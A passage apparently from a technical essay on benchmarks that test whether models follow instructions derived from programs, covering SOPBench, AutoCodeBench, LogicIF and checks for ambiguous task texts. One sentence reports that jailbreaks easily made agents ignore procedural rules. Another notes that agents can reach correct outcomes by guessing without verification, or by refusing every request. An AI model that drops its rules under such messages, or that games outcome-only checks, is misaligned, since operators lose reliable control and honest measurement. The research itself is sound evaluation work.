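Writing the rules in code also makes it easy to create test cases. Li and colleagues give the example of booking a driving test, which has three conditions: the user is old enough, is eligible for the test, and has requested a valid time slot. Each condition can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and only one of them allows the booking. A language model makes up a user and database records to match a given combination. The combination determines the right decision, so nobody has to label the case.

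An agent passes a case only if it passes three checks:

- It never took an action when the code found that the conditions for it weren't met.
- The database at the end is the same as the one the oracle produces.
- It made every required verification before the action that depended on it.

For the last check, Li and colleagues draw the rules as a graph, with arrows from each action to the verifications it requires, and compare the agent's tool calls with the graph. They added this check because an agent can make the right decision by guessing. If a user really is 17 and has passed the knowledge test, an agent that books the driving test without verifying anything still leaves the database in the correct state. An agent that refuses every request also leaves the database in the correct state whenever refusal is correct.

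SOPBench is stricter about how a model gets to its answer than PACIFIC or LogicIFGen, which can only infer the method from the values a model reports. An agent's tool calls leave a record, so a program can check what the agent did. The record doesn't show whether the agent used the results. An agent could make all the right verification calls, ignore what they return, and guess.

The current version of SOPBench has 167 tools and more than 900 test cases in seven areas, from banking to hotel bookings. Of the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested, o4-mini-high did particularly well. A table in *FM SO.P* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its SOPBench pass rate as 76.1%, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4.1, 62.1% for GPT-4o and 15.8% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better. The more lasting finding may be that results varied widely between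 areas. o4-mini-high passed 95.5% of the university cases but only 43.6% of the library ones. Li and colleagues also found that jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model disregard its instructions, easily got agents to ignore the rules.

More recent evidence from *CXBench* (2026) suggests that checking the process is essential for this kind of task. The benchmark tests customer service agents in regulated industries and scores the outcome and the process separately. Across seven models, agents in banking reached the right outcome in 94.3% of cases but got both the outcome and the process right in only 5.7%. For government benefits, the figures were 84.3% and 4.3%. Even in telecommunications and utilities, where agents did best, only 26.4% of cases passed on both.

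How worrying this is depends on which rules the agents broke. One rule in *CXBench* requires an insurance agent to read the policy summary before it checks whether the person reporting has the authority to do so. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 cases with a good outcome and a bad process. If an agent did both steps in the wrong order, the customer might never notice, though a regulator might. Skipping the authority check altogether would be much more serious, but a single pass rate for the process counts both failures equally.

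### Code

A model can also respond with its own program. In this format, familiar from programming courses, a problem statement describes what a program should do, and the grader runs each submission on a set of tests. In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the problem statement last, although it would be more natural to write it first.

Chou and colleagues start with real code snippets from GitHub. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turns each snippet into a complete solution and writes test inputs for it, about ten or more, including unusual ones. The researchers run the solution on these inputs and record the outputs as the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 then writes a problem statement based on the solution and the tests. A model being tested receives the statement and up to three example tests. It passes if its program produces the recorded outputs on all the tests, even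 if its code differs from the original solution.

A solution will pass its own tests even if it has a bug. As with LogicIFGen, the text has to describe what the code actually does, including any bugs.

The problem statement is hard to get right because it must cover all the behaviour that the tests check without giving away the method, which the solver is meant to find. Usually it can do both. For example, if a solution finds the most common word in a text and settles ties in favour of the word that appears first, the statement can give the rule for ties without explaining how to count words.

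Sometimes a problem statement can't accurately describe what a program returns without revealing its method. Suppose a solution makes up a sum of money by repeatedly taking the largest coin that fits, and returns the number of coins. To make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it takes a 4 and two 1s and returns 3, although two 3s would have been enough. If the statement defines the task as finding the smallest possible number of coins, a model that solves it correctly will answer 2 and be marked wrong. If the statement describes taking the largest coin each time, it is accurate but reveals the whole solution. LogicIFGen doesn't have this problem, because its text is supposed to spell out the method.

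Chou and colleagues found that language models tend to leave things out of problem statements. For instance, the models often failed to name the function that the tests would call, which makes a problem almost impossible to pass. So the prompt for writing statements requires each one to specify the programming language, describe the task precisely, name every function and class that the tests use, define the types and ranges of inputs and outputs, and include the example tests. The statement also must not contain hints to the solution.

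Chou and colleagues then filter the problems. They have a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, try each problem ten times, and they discard the problem as too easy if every attempt succeeds. This removed a quarter of the Python problems. It also raises the proportion of faulty problems, because a problem whose statement doesn't match its tests will rarely look easy. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then reviews the remaining problems. Among other things, it looks for tests that check requirements the statement doesn't mention.

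The review seems to have removed many of the faulty problems. Chou and colleagues tracked the scores of five models through each stage on a sample of 3,600 problems, and all five scored 4.9 to 7.5 percentage points higher after the review. Removing problems that no model could fairly be expected to solve would explain the increase, although the discarded problems may simply have been difficult.

The finished benchmark has 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages. Six human annotators checked problems in six of the languages and judged 87.6% of them valid, so about one in eight was still faulty. The true share of faulty problems could be higher, because the annotators could see DeepSeek-R1's comments, which may have influenced them. The annotators also checked none of the problems in the other 14 languages, which Chou and colleagues translated from existing problems in other programming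 languages rather than generating directly.

Faulty problems limit what can be concluded from the scores. Claude Opus 4, the best model that Chou and colleagues tested in 2025, solved 52.4% of the problems. In the six languages that the annotators checked, about a third of the problems were not solved by any model. If all the faulty problems were in that group, they would make up more than a third of it. The unsolved problems should therefore not be treated as a measure of how much models have left to learn.

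Models also did better when they could see the error messages from a failed attempt and try again. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 48.1% to 59.7% after three rounds. Chou and colleagues attribute the improvement to models fixing common coding errors. Some of it may have come from messages that revealed a requirement missing from the statement, in which case the first attempt failed largely because the statement was incomplete.

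### The four kinds of response compared

In the table, the text is whatever the model under test has to follow.

| Response | Where the text comes from | What the grader runs | What the grader compares | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | People write it to match the code | The chain of operations | The model's result for each operation with the program's | Dreyfuss and colleagues |
| Free text | People and a language model write it before the checker | The checker, on the response | Nothing; the checker returns yes or no | Dong and colleagues |
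| Actions | People design the rules and state them in prose and code | The coded rules, alongside the agent | The agent's tool calls and final database with those the rules allow | Li and colleagues |
| Code | A language model writes it from the solution and tests | The model's program, on the test inputs | The program's outputs with the solution's | Chou and colleagues |

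## Instructions that do not fix what the program does

Premise 1 is that anyone who follows the instruction correctly on an input gets the program's output. It is easy to violate, because a few hundred words of English often permit several behaviours where the program has only one. A model can then follow the instruction correctly and still lose credit, and its score looks the same as if it had made a mistake.

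### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory texts

Software engineers were classifying these defects long before language models, because they have always had to build programs from other people's descriptions. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, use three of the standard types:

- An incomplete text doesn't cover every kind of input that can occur.
- An ambiguous text has more than one interpretation.
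- A contradictory text contains statements that conflict.

Here is a tiny function for each, with a text that has the defect.

| Defect | What the function does | Text | Input | Function's output | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Returns the average of a list, or 0 if the list is empty | "Add up the numbers and divide by how many there are." | An empty list | 0 | No answer exists |
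| Ambiguous | Counts the numbers above 1 and below 5 | "Count the numbers between 1 and 5." | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Contradictory | Rounds a number down | "Round the number down, so that 2.7 becomes 3." | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |

The types overlap. It would be reasonable to call the second text incomplete, because adding "leave out 1 and 5 themselves" would repair it. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats missing detail as one of four kinds of ambiguity. The other three come from a word, a phrase or a grammatical structure with more than one meaning.

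Their definition of ambiguity is useful because it refers to what the program returns. A text is ambiguous only if it has two plausible readings, *I* and *J*, and some input *x* for which the outputs *F<sub>I</sub>(x)* and *F<sub>J</sub>(x)* differ. One of their examples has the same double meaning as "remove the repeats" in the first section.

A defect therefore affects the score only on some inputs. If the list is 2, 3, 4, both readings of "between 1 and 5" give 3. An ambiguous instruction can go unnoticed in a benchmark for years, until someone adds a test input on which the readings give different results.

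Some instructions omit a necessary detail but still look complete. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, the text is "Given a positive integer n, return the product of the digits." The program multiplies only the odd digits, so for 3526 it returns 15, while the product of all four digits is 180. Yang and colleagues classify this text as vague, but few readers would wonder which digits to include. The text describes a different function, so a model that follows it perfectly gets no credit, and nothing in the wording would prompt the model to ask a question.

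It is also easy to misstate what a program returns. In a paper about ambiguity, Yang and colleagues give "pattern" as an example of an ambiguous word, which could mean either a literal piece of text or a regular expression, a compact notation for describing many pieces of text at once. They give the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b" and the pattern `a*`, and list the first three strings as the output under the second reading. But `a*` means any number of a's, including none, so a search for it also succeeds in "b". Running the code avoids mistakes like this about the output, but not mistakes in the text.

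### What the tests check, what the text requires and what the program does

For TestJack, a tool that audits coding benchmarks, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, assume that a well-made task has three sets of behaviour, each contained in the next:

tested ⊆ required ⊆ shown

Tested behaviour is what the tests check. Required behaviour is what the text states or reasonably implies. Shown behaviour is everything the reference program does, and it is the largest set because a program can't leave any behaviour unspecified.

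Suppose the text is "List the different numbers in *A*", and the program lists them from smallest to largest. For 3, 1, 3 it returns 1, 3. The order is an incidental choice, meaning that it appears in the program's output but the text doesn't require it, so a fair test would also accept 3, 1.

People who write tests by hand can ask whether the text requires each thing they check, though they don't always do so. With a derived instruction, the test is the program's output, which reflects every choice the program makes on the input. If the text leaves one of those choices open, the test checks something the text doesn't require, and the first inclusion fails. The only way to prevent this is for the text to cover everything that can affect the output. This is a much higher standard than people normally apply to instructions, and it explains why LogicIFGen's prompt requires every loop, condition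 and counter.

Yao and colleagues avoid writing tests from the reference program alone because such tests penalise an agent for not copying the program. They mention PatchDiff, an earlier tool that runs an agent's code and the reference code side by side and looks for differences. PatchDiff's developers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing solutions they reviewed as wrong, and they couldn't tell whether most of the solutions were right or wrong.

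One of Yao and colleagues' own cases shows how small an incidental choice can be. The task is to write software that monitors a service, declares it recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row, and reports its counters. When that number is two, the reference program counts to 2, resets the counter, and then reports 0. All seven agent solutions that Yao and colleagues audited reported 2. The instructions don't specify whether the reset comes before or after the report, and both make sense. The benchmark's own tests didn't check this counter, so all seven passed. Tests made by recording everything the reference program reported would have failed all seven.

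This task comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks. Yao and colleagues found that 29 of them have at least one requirement like this, which the text doesn't state and most of the models that otherwise passed the task didn't meet. They point out that a model may infer an unstated requirement and still skip it because meeting it earns no credit in the tests, so some of the 29 texts may be clear enough. Still, the texts that people write for coding agents probably leave open a lot that a recorded output would settle.

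The second inclusion can also fail, when the text requires something the program doesn't do. A model then loses credit because it followed the text. The only problem that running the program rules out is tests that contradict the reference program.

### Two errors in LogicIF

Zhang and colleagues print five failed attempts in full, one for each type of error they distinguish, and attribute all five to the model. According to a caption, the instruction given to the model "could correctly describe the logic". In three cases, the text is clear and the model made a mistake. In the other two, the text contains a sentence that supports the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the possibility that the text supports those answers.

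The first of these two cases comes from Codeforces problem 1481D. The function starts with a row of *n* empty places and keeps a heap of the empty stretches. In each round it takes out the longest stretch (or the leftmost of several equally long ones), writes the next number in the middle of it, and puts back whatever remains on either side. The instruction represents each stretch as a triple of numbers. With *n* = 6 and the places numbered from 0 to 5, it goes like this:

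| Round | Stretch taken out | Stretches left in heap | Stretches put back | Stretches now in heap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–5 | 0 | 0–1 and 3–5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3–5 | 1 | 3 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0–1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | None | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | None | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | None | 0 |

One of the trackers is `max_heap_size`. Under the steps in the text, it starts at 1, and the model compares it with the size of the heap right after taking a stretch out. The largest of those sizes, listed in the third column, is 2, which the program returns. But `max_heap_size` is described at the end of the text as "the largest number of triples that ever sat in heap at once", and that number, in the last column, is 3.

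The model answered 3. Its written reasoning shows that it checked the size after each removal, as the steps require, but also raised the maximum after putting stretches back. The rest of its answer was right, including the finished row and the other tracker, but it got no credit for this input.

The program's answer is defensible. The steps specify when to check, and a careful reader could treat the closing explanation as a loose summary. But that explanation is the only place where the text defines `max_heap_size`, and a reader who takes it seriously will notice that the steps miss the peak. The tracker's name also suggests that it should record the peak. The mistake probably began when a language model added a tracker called `max_heap_size` but measured the size at a point that misses the maximum. The model that wrote the description then based its explanation on the tracker's name rather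 than on what the code does.

This conflict arises for every *n* of 3 or more. Every peak comes just before a removal, so the largest size after a removal is one less than the peak, and the program's value is too low by 1. A model that follows the explanation will fail every test input except the smallest. It must get all of an instruction's test inputs right to pass, so it will fail the instruction.

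The second case, from Codeforces problem 2018B, is about when to stop. The function combines the numbers in a list by exclusive-or (XOR), the operation on binary numbers that the second section described. In this example the list has eight numbers, and *x* is the position of the current one, starting at 7. The text introduces "a loop that keeps going until x becomes zero" and then gives five steps for each round:

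1. XOR the number at position *x* into the running total.
2. Add 1 to the XOR counter.
3. If *x* is zero, stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the next *x* (here, one less than the current one) and add 1 to another counter.
5. Go back to the first step.

In the seventh round *x* is 1, and step 4 changes it to 0. The loop is now over according to the sentence that introduces it, but according to the numbered steps there is one more round, which uses the number at position 0 and stops at step 3. The program does the eighth round and returns 24 with eight XORs. The model stopped after the seventh round and answered 21.

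According to Zhang and colleagues, the model did things in the wrong order because it began an eighth round but checked for zero before doing the XOR. This describes the numbered steps accurately, but the fifth step repeats the other rule, which is to carry on "until x finally reaches zero and you exit". Two statements in the text therefore support stopping, while the sequence of steps goes against it.

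The best argument for the interpretation that matches the program is that step 3 would otherwise be pointless, because *x* would never be zero there if the loop ended as soon as *x* became zero. A reader who assumes that every step has a purpose can work out that the eighth round must happen. But the instructions are supposed to be clear enough to follow over the telephone, so readers shouldn't need such a clever inference.

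In both cases the detailed steps match the program, but an extra sentence restates them less precisely. A reviewer who checks whether the text covers every line of the code could easily approve both texts, because every line is covered and the extra sentence doesn't correspond to any of them. Shorter instructions might have been more accurate.

The benchmark has 426 instructions, and Zhang and colleagues chose these five cases to illustrate types of error, so two out of five is not an estimate of how often this happens. The cases do show that a wrong answer can be consistent with part of the text, and that careful researchers can examine such an answer and notice only the model's mistake.

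### Gaps in short instructions

Even short instructions can be incomplete. Each of PACIFIC's 22 operations has an English version of a sentence or two, and several of these don't cover every value the operation can receive. The gaps didn't affect the scores Dreyfuss and colleagues published, but they would matter to anyone who used the English versions.

One operation subtracts 1 from each character of a string, where "a becomes z". It is unclear what happens to a capital A, which could become Z by analogy or @, the character before A in the standard numbering of characters on computers. The question would come up often, because another operation turns the number 1 into the string "aA". Digits are ambiguous too. The character before 0 in the standard numbering is a slash, but a reader might wrap around to 9 or leave digits unchanged.

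Another operation divides a number by 118 and returns the chemical element whose position, counting from 1, equals the remainder. If the number is 118, the remainder is 0, and no element has that position. Oganesson, the 118th element, would be a sensible answer. A Python program that looked up index −1 would happen to return oganesson, because Python uses −1 for the last item in a list. The same lookup in Java would crash, so versions of the operation in different programming languages could disagree with each other as well as with the text.

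A third operation moves letters before "m" in the alphabet to the start of a string and letters after "m" to the end, keeping the order within each group. The instruction doesn't cover "m" itself. For "timer", the literal reading leaves "m" between the two groups and gives "iemtr". A program that sorts letters into "before m" and "everything else" would return "ietmr", and one that puts "m" in the first group would return "imetr".

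The Roman numeral operation may have the largest gap. It accepts any remainder from 0 to 9,999, but standard Roman numerals have no zero and stop at 3,999, so 6,001 of the 10,000 possible remainders have no standard answer. The generator's limits on length may keep most large numbers out of the chains, however.

A person could resolve any of these ambiguities by asking a question, but a model in this kind of test can't. If it interprets an early step in a chain differently from the program, every later result can be wrong.

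### What defective descriptions do to scores

Several studies have deliberately damaged descriptions and measured the effect. They all ask models to write code rather than work through the steps by hand, so the numbers may not apply to derived instructions. But the grading works the same way, in that the expected output stays fixed when the text changes.

Larbi and colleagues started with two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 exercises) and MBPP (974). They had GPT-4 write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each exercise's description. For an exercise that asks for the volume of a triangular prism, the incomplete version omits "triangular", and the ambiguous one describes a three-sided form stretched across a distance. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten descriptions and judged that 93% had the intended defect, and the team corrected the rest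 by hand. The team then had seven models write code from the original and defective descriptions, and graded the code with the original tests.

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval exercises that three of the models solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
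| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

When the descriptions were contradictory, 89% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error but failed at least one test, so there was usually no crash to suggest a problem with the description.

Larbi and colleagues interpret the drops as a lack of robustness in the models, which is partly right, since a good assistant would notice a contradiction and ask about it. But the models had no one to ask, and the tests accepted only the original behaviour. GPT-4 lost about nine-tenths of its credit without becoming any worse at programming. A newer model might guess the intended behaviour more often, but if a description supports two incompatible outputs, greater skill does not make one of them correct. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop may also come from the rewording itself, because the models had probably seen many of these exercises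 in training.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect with subtler changes. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 exercises from HumanEval and the larger BigCodeBench. People individually checked 1,312 of the 5,216 versions. Six models released between 2023 and January 2025 tried each version five times. On average, the share of correct first attempts fell by 7.22 percentage points.

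Even that average seems to depend heavily on one odd result. On the BigCodeBench exercises, GPT-4 lost 27 to 32 points with every kind of ambiguity, while the other five models lost about 10 at most and occasionally improved. On HumanEval, GPT-4 lost only 4 to 13. Its BigCodeBench drop was nearly the same size for four different kinds of wording, so it looks more like a problem with how GPT-4 was run than a reaction to ambiguity. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, the average drop is about 4.4 points.

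Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing each model's five answers to the same description and counting how many pairs got different test results. For GPT-4 on HumanEval, the share of such pairs rose from 14.1% with the original descriptions to 28.3% with the ambiguous ones. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 6.8% to 17.5%. We would expect this increase if a model interpreted the same description differently on different attempts, although descriptions that are merely harder to understand could have a similar effect.

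The third study, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), let models ask questions. It deleted one to three details from each of 419 competition problems and changed nothing else. A model could either write code or ask a question, and if it asked about a deleted detail, it got that detail back. Scores were still 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than with the full text. GPT-5, for example, fell from 52.5% to 41.1%. It asked an average of 0.7 questions per problem, though recovering all the missing details would have taken about 1.6.

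Some of these failures, however, were the models' mistakes. In one case, Fang and colleagues deleted the assurance that a stack of cards always has at least one card. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed when it had to remove a card, although the text still began by describing a stack of 100 cards. In another, they deleted a worked example from a problem about finding the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The model produced a longer palindrome than necessary, although the text still specified the shortest. In both cases the deleted text was a helpful reminder, but the remaining text already ruled out what the model did.

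So a lower score after a deletion doesn't prove that the text became under-specified. It would also be a mistake to assume that a LogicIF instruction was clear because the answer to it was wrong. To tell whether a text is clear or under-specified, somebody has to read it and work out which answers it permits.

### Unstated requirements in large benchmarks

The studies above added the defects deliberately. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark in which agents change real software projects, gives some idea of how often such defects occur when people are trying to be clear. Each of its 731 public tasks has a description written by people, with a problem statement, a list of requirements and details of the interface. Hidden tests determine whether the agent's code is correct.

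In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480 of them. The largest group of defects involved the software that ran the tests. But in 141 tasks, or 19% of all tasks, the main defect was that the tests required something the description never stated. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 of these and discarded 22. They found another 15 tasks in which the description contradicted the tests, and repaired 10 and discarded 5.

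In a typical task, from a project called vuls, the agent was supposed to use the name of an application's folder when the application had no name of its own. Two agents did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference program removes the ".app" ending. The description didn't mention this, so the repair added it. Most of the 119 repairs were similarly short, and specified details such as an exact value, a piece of text, an order or the form of a function call. People tend to overlook such details when describing a program, even though the code has to specify them.

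For the engineers who did the repairs, a description had to state any behaviour that the reference program adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the program achieves it. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks for which this was impossible because the test depended on details of how the reference program was written, and stating those details would have given the solution away. They also discarded tasks in which the test was at fault, because they never changed a test to match a description.

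The figure of 141 could be too low as a count of unfair tasks, because Dan and colleagues counted each task once, under its main defect. A task with a broken test environment and an unstated requirement might therefore appear only in the first group. The figure could also be too high. Only 25 of the 119 repairs came from complaints that engineers had investigated and confirmed, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set. An agent could perhaps have guessed some of those missing details from the surrounding code, in which case leaving them out did little harm.

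Dan and colleagues also cite an audit by OpenAI, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. That figure includes tasks broken for reasons other than unstated requirements, but it supports the view that the problem was widespread.

On the 642 tasks left in the repaired benchmark, the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved between 87.2% and 99.4%, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 95.5% of these tasks, but 51.4% of the original 731 when Yao and colleagues tested it. It is unclear how much of this 44-point difference is due to the repairs, because Yao and colleagues used a lower reasoning setting and different agent software, and the original set included the 89 tasks that Dan and colleagues later discarded. But the original tasks have so many known defects that failing one is weak evidence that the model didn't do what the description asked.

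## Checking an instruction against its program

Someone who derives an instruction from a program can check it against that program for mismatches before testing any models, while most people who write instructions can only check them against what they meant. The simplest check is to read the instruction and the program side by side. More elaborate checks involve rebuilding the program from the instruction, comparing how several models interpret the instruction, or turning the instruction into tests.

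### Reading the text against the code

Zhang and colleagues report that 97% of LogicIFEval's instructions fully and correctly describe the function, and that their annotators agreed 97.79% of the time. The annotators, five PhD-level computer scientists who co-authored the paper, checked whether the text accurately described every line of the code.

How many instructions they checked is less clear. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues write that two independent experts examined each instruction, which sounds like all 426. Their appendix describes a random sample of 136, split into four batches with two annotators each:

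| Batch | Instructions | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 2 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 3 | 34 | 33 | 1 |
| 4 | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 136 | 133 | 3 |

The total, 133 out of 136, rounds to 97.79%, so the published percentages almost certainly come from the sample. The language model alone probably reviewed the other 290 instructions.

Agreement is also different from correctness. Two annotators who approved everything would always agree, however bad the instructions were. Zhang and colleagues break down the verdicts only for batch 3, where both annotators approved 32 instructions, both rejected one, and they disagreed about the remaining one. If all the shared verdicts in the other batches were approvals, both annotators approved 132 of the 136 instructions, or 97.06%, which would explain the 97%.

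On that assumption, only 5 of the 272 individual verdicts were rejections. Two people who each rejected that share of instructions at random would agree 96.4% of the time, so the high agreement mostly reflects how rare rejections were. Four instructions were rejected by at least one annotator, but only one of the four was rejected by both.

The same assumption gives a rough defect rate. If all four instructions were defective, the rate in the sample was 2.9%. With a sample this size, the rate in the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%, or roughly 4 to 30 instructions. If only the instruction that both annotators rejected was defective, the benchmark's rate could be anything up to about 4%.

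These ranges account for sampling error but not for defects the annotators missed. The annotators started from the code and, like the model reviewer, looked for omissions, so they could easily miss a false sentence added to an instruction, like those in the two LogicIF instructions from the previous section.

One remedy is to check in the other direction too, by finding the code that makes each sentence of the text true. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a similar check for assertions, which are statements about how a program should behave, comparing the English and formal versions clause by clause in both directions. A reviewer who checked the heap instruction this way would find that it defines `max_heap_size` as the most triples ever in the heap, but that no line of code records that number.

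### Rebuilding the program from the text

A round-trip check relies on execution rather than a reader's judgement. A model that sees only the instruction writes a new program from it, and the tester runs the new program and the original on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, either the instruction is flawed or the model made a mistake in writing the new program.

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) developed *Clover*, an early version of this check. They wrote 60 short textbook programs, each with an English description and formal annotations, which state precisely what the program requires and guarantees. GPT-4 tried to rebuild each part from the others, and Clover accepted a program only if it passed six checks. With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 versions with deliberate errors. It also rejected nine programs from another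 research group's collection, six of which were wrong. In five of those six, the description and the stated input conditions contained contradictions.

Clover's record comes from combining its checks. The check most relevant here, in which GPT-4 rebuilt the code from the description alone, was much weaker by itself. Sun and colleagues changed only the descriptions of the 60 programs, so that each required either more or less than its program did. One round of rebuilding caught 39 of the 60 changes. It also wrongly rejected 11 of the 60 correct programs, largely because GPT-4 made syntax errors in Dafny, the fairly obscure language they were written in.

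Sun and colleagues compared outputs on five inputs per program, which may have been too few. An ambiguity like "between 1 and 5" changes the output only at 1 and 5, so the inputs have to include the edges of every condition. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, generate 1,000 inputs for each task. A language model produces some typical and extreme inputs, and a program then varies them, such as by changing a number's sign or a list's length.

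GPT-4 may also have ignored some of the changes and written the program it expected. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, offer a way to measure this. They wanted to compare models without paying people to write exercises, so they had each model describe some code and then rebuild it from its own description. Let *R*(*t*) be the share of programs rebuilt from a text *t* that pass the original program's tests. The contribution of the description *y*, which they call the forward lift, is:

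Lift = *R*(*y*) − *R*("TODO: Implement.")

The second term is the success rate when the model gets an uninformative comment. On HumanEval, Gemini Nano 2 rebuilt 18.9% of the programs with its descriptions, but the lift was only 3.7 points, so it would have rebuilt about 15% without them. DeepSeekCoder-33B rebuilt 40.2%, with a lift of 30.4 points. The code around the gap, probably including the function's name, was sometimes enough to rebuild the program without a description.

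The same comparison would be useful for a derived instruction, especially if made one sentence at a time. If a model can rebuild the program with a sentence deleted, a successful round trip is no evidence that the sentence is accurate. The heap instruction might well pass a round trip despite the false definition at its end, because its steps are enough to rebuild the program. A model that follows them will get the right values whether or not it notices the error.

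Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could also get a perfect round-trip score by copying the code into its description and then copying it back out. To discourage verbose descriptions, they allowed only 128 characters, whereas LogicIFEval's instructions average 3,428. An instruction containing copied code could still be accurate, but it would read less like ordinary language. A successful round trip shows that a model can recover the program from the text, but a person might still find the text impossible to follow.

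Very general descriptions have the opposite problem. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026), a model describes a function's overall purpose in a few sentences and then rebuilds the function from that description. The method relies on losing details, because this produces slightly different programs that developers can use to check whether their tests catch small faults. Someone checking an instruction can't tell from such a difference alone whether the description left something out or the model rebuilt the function badly.

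### Describing the program afresh

Clover also tested the other direction by having GPT-4 write a new description from the code and compare it with the existing one. This caught 57 of the 60 altered descriptions, many more than rebuilding the code did. The result is a little surprising, because Sun and colleagues warn that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions and additions unless the two texts contradicted each other. It must have helped that the descriptions were only a sentence or so long.

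*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a tool for checking formal specifications against plain-English requirements. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. Suppose the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the specification mistakenly removes the last one. If the first model had read the requirement, it might miss the mistake because it would expect the two to match. Since it hasn't, it will report that the result contains all the elements except the last, and the second model can easily spot the difference.

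Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. In about a third of the pairs, the specification had a new form but the same meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by flagging anything that looked edited. The score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs flagged. A single model that saw both sides scored 79.6 to 84.0, depending on the language, and the tool scored 87.9 to 93.1. Part of the difference came from extra guidance in the tool's prompts. When the single model had the same guidance, the tool led by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Showing the specification to the second model as well lowered the tool's score by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

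Most of the tool's gain came from fewer false alarms, which weakens the case for preventing reviewers from seeing both sides. For specifications in Lean, one of the four languages, the tool caught 88.4% of real mismatches, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the same guidance. The tool caught more only in Dafny, with 94.5% compared with 92.3%. Someone building a benchmark can discard good instructions because there are plenty of other functions to use, but a defective instruction that passes review can make every model lose credit. A single model that sees both sides and has a list of common mismatches may therefore be the better reviewer for benchmarks.

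The advantage may also be temporary. Amster and colleagues tested four judges in the version where the judge also saw the specification. Compared with a single model that had the same guidance, the weakest judge gained up to 27 points and the strongest gained nothing.

### Executing the text in two ways

When a rebuilt program gives the wrong output, it would help to know whether the model misread the text or made a coding mistake. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of execution to deal with a similar problem. It predicts what a correct program would return, given a task description and one input but no reference program.

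A model produces answers in two ways. It writes code from the description for a computer to run, and it writes pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps, and works through it itself. Each method produces ten answers, and the most common answer overall becomes the final answer. If all the answers from one method agree, they count for more.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4 Turbo predicted correctly on 76 LiveCodeBench problems. Han and colleagues divided the problems by whether the generated code passed all of its tests.

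| Generated code | Running the code | Hand execution | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 86.7 | 97.3 |
| Wrong | 39.4 | 53.9 | 51.1 |

Hand execution avoids some coding mistakes but introduces other mistakes, especially in calculations of more than about 100 steps. On a larger set of 442 problems, the combined vote was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a vote among only the answers from running code. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with both methods.

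Comparing the rebuilt program with hand execution is more useful for derived instructions because they come with a reference output. If the program gets an input wrong and hand execution gets it right, a coding mistake is the likely cause. If both give the same wrong answer, somebody should reread the text. The two checks are only partly independent, because the same model reads the text for both and can misread it the same way twice.

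### When solvers agree

An unclear instruction seems likely to produce a variety of answers, and several tools for detecting ambiguity depend on this. They have a model write several programs from a description, then group the programs that give the same outputs. If there is more than one group, the tools treat that as a warning that the description is unclear.

Richter and Papadakis found that the warning is often absent. One of their examples, from the exercise collection MBPP, is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models they tested consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of either kind, but the exercise's tests require the largest whole number. Because the models made the same mistake every time, their programs gave no sign that the instruction was unclear.

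Detrimental semantic collapse occurs when all of a model's programs for a task behave identically on the test inputs and are all wrong. With ten attempts per task, this happened on at least 10% of the original MBPP tasks for each of the three models tested. When the descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, it happened on 23% to 55%. The programs varied more on average when the descriptions were defective, so disagreement is still a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a description is sound.

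More attempts help, but slowly. The table gives the percentage of tasks with a shared wrong answer for GPT-4.1-mini, using the original descriptions.

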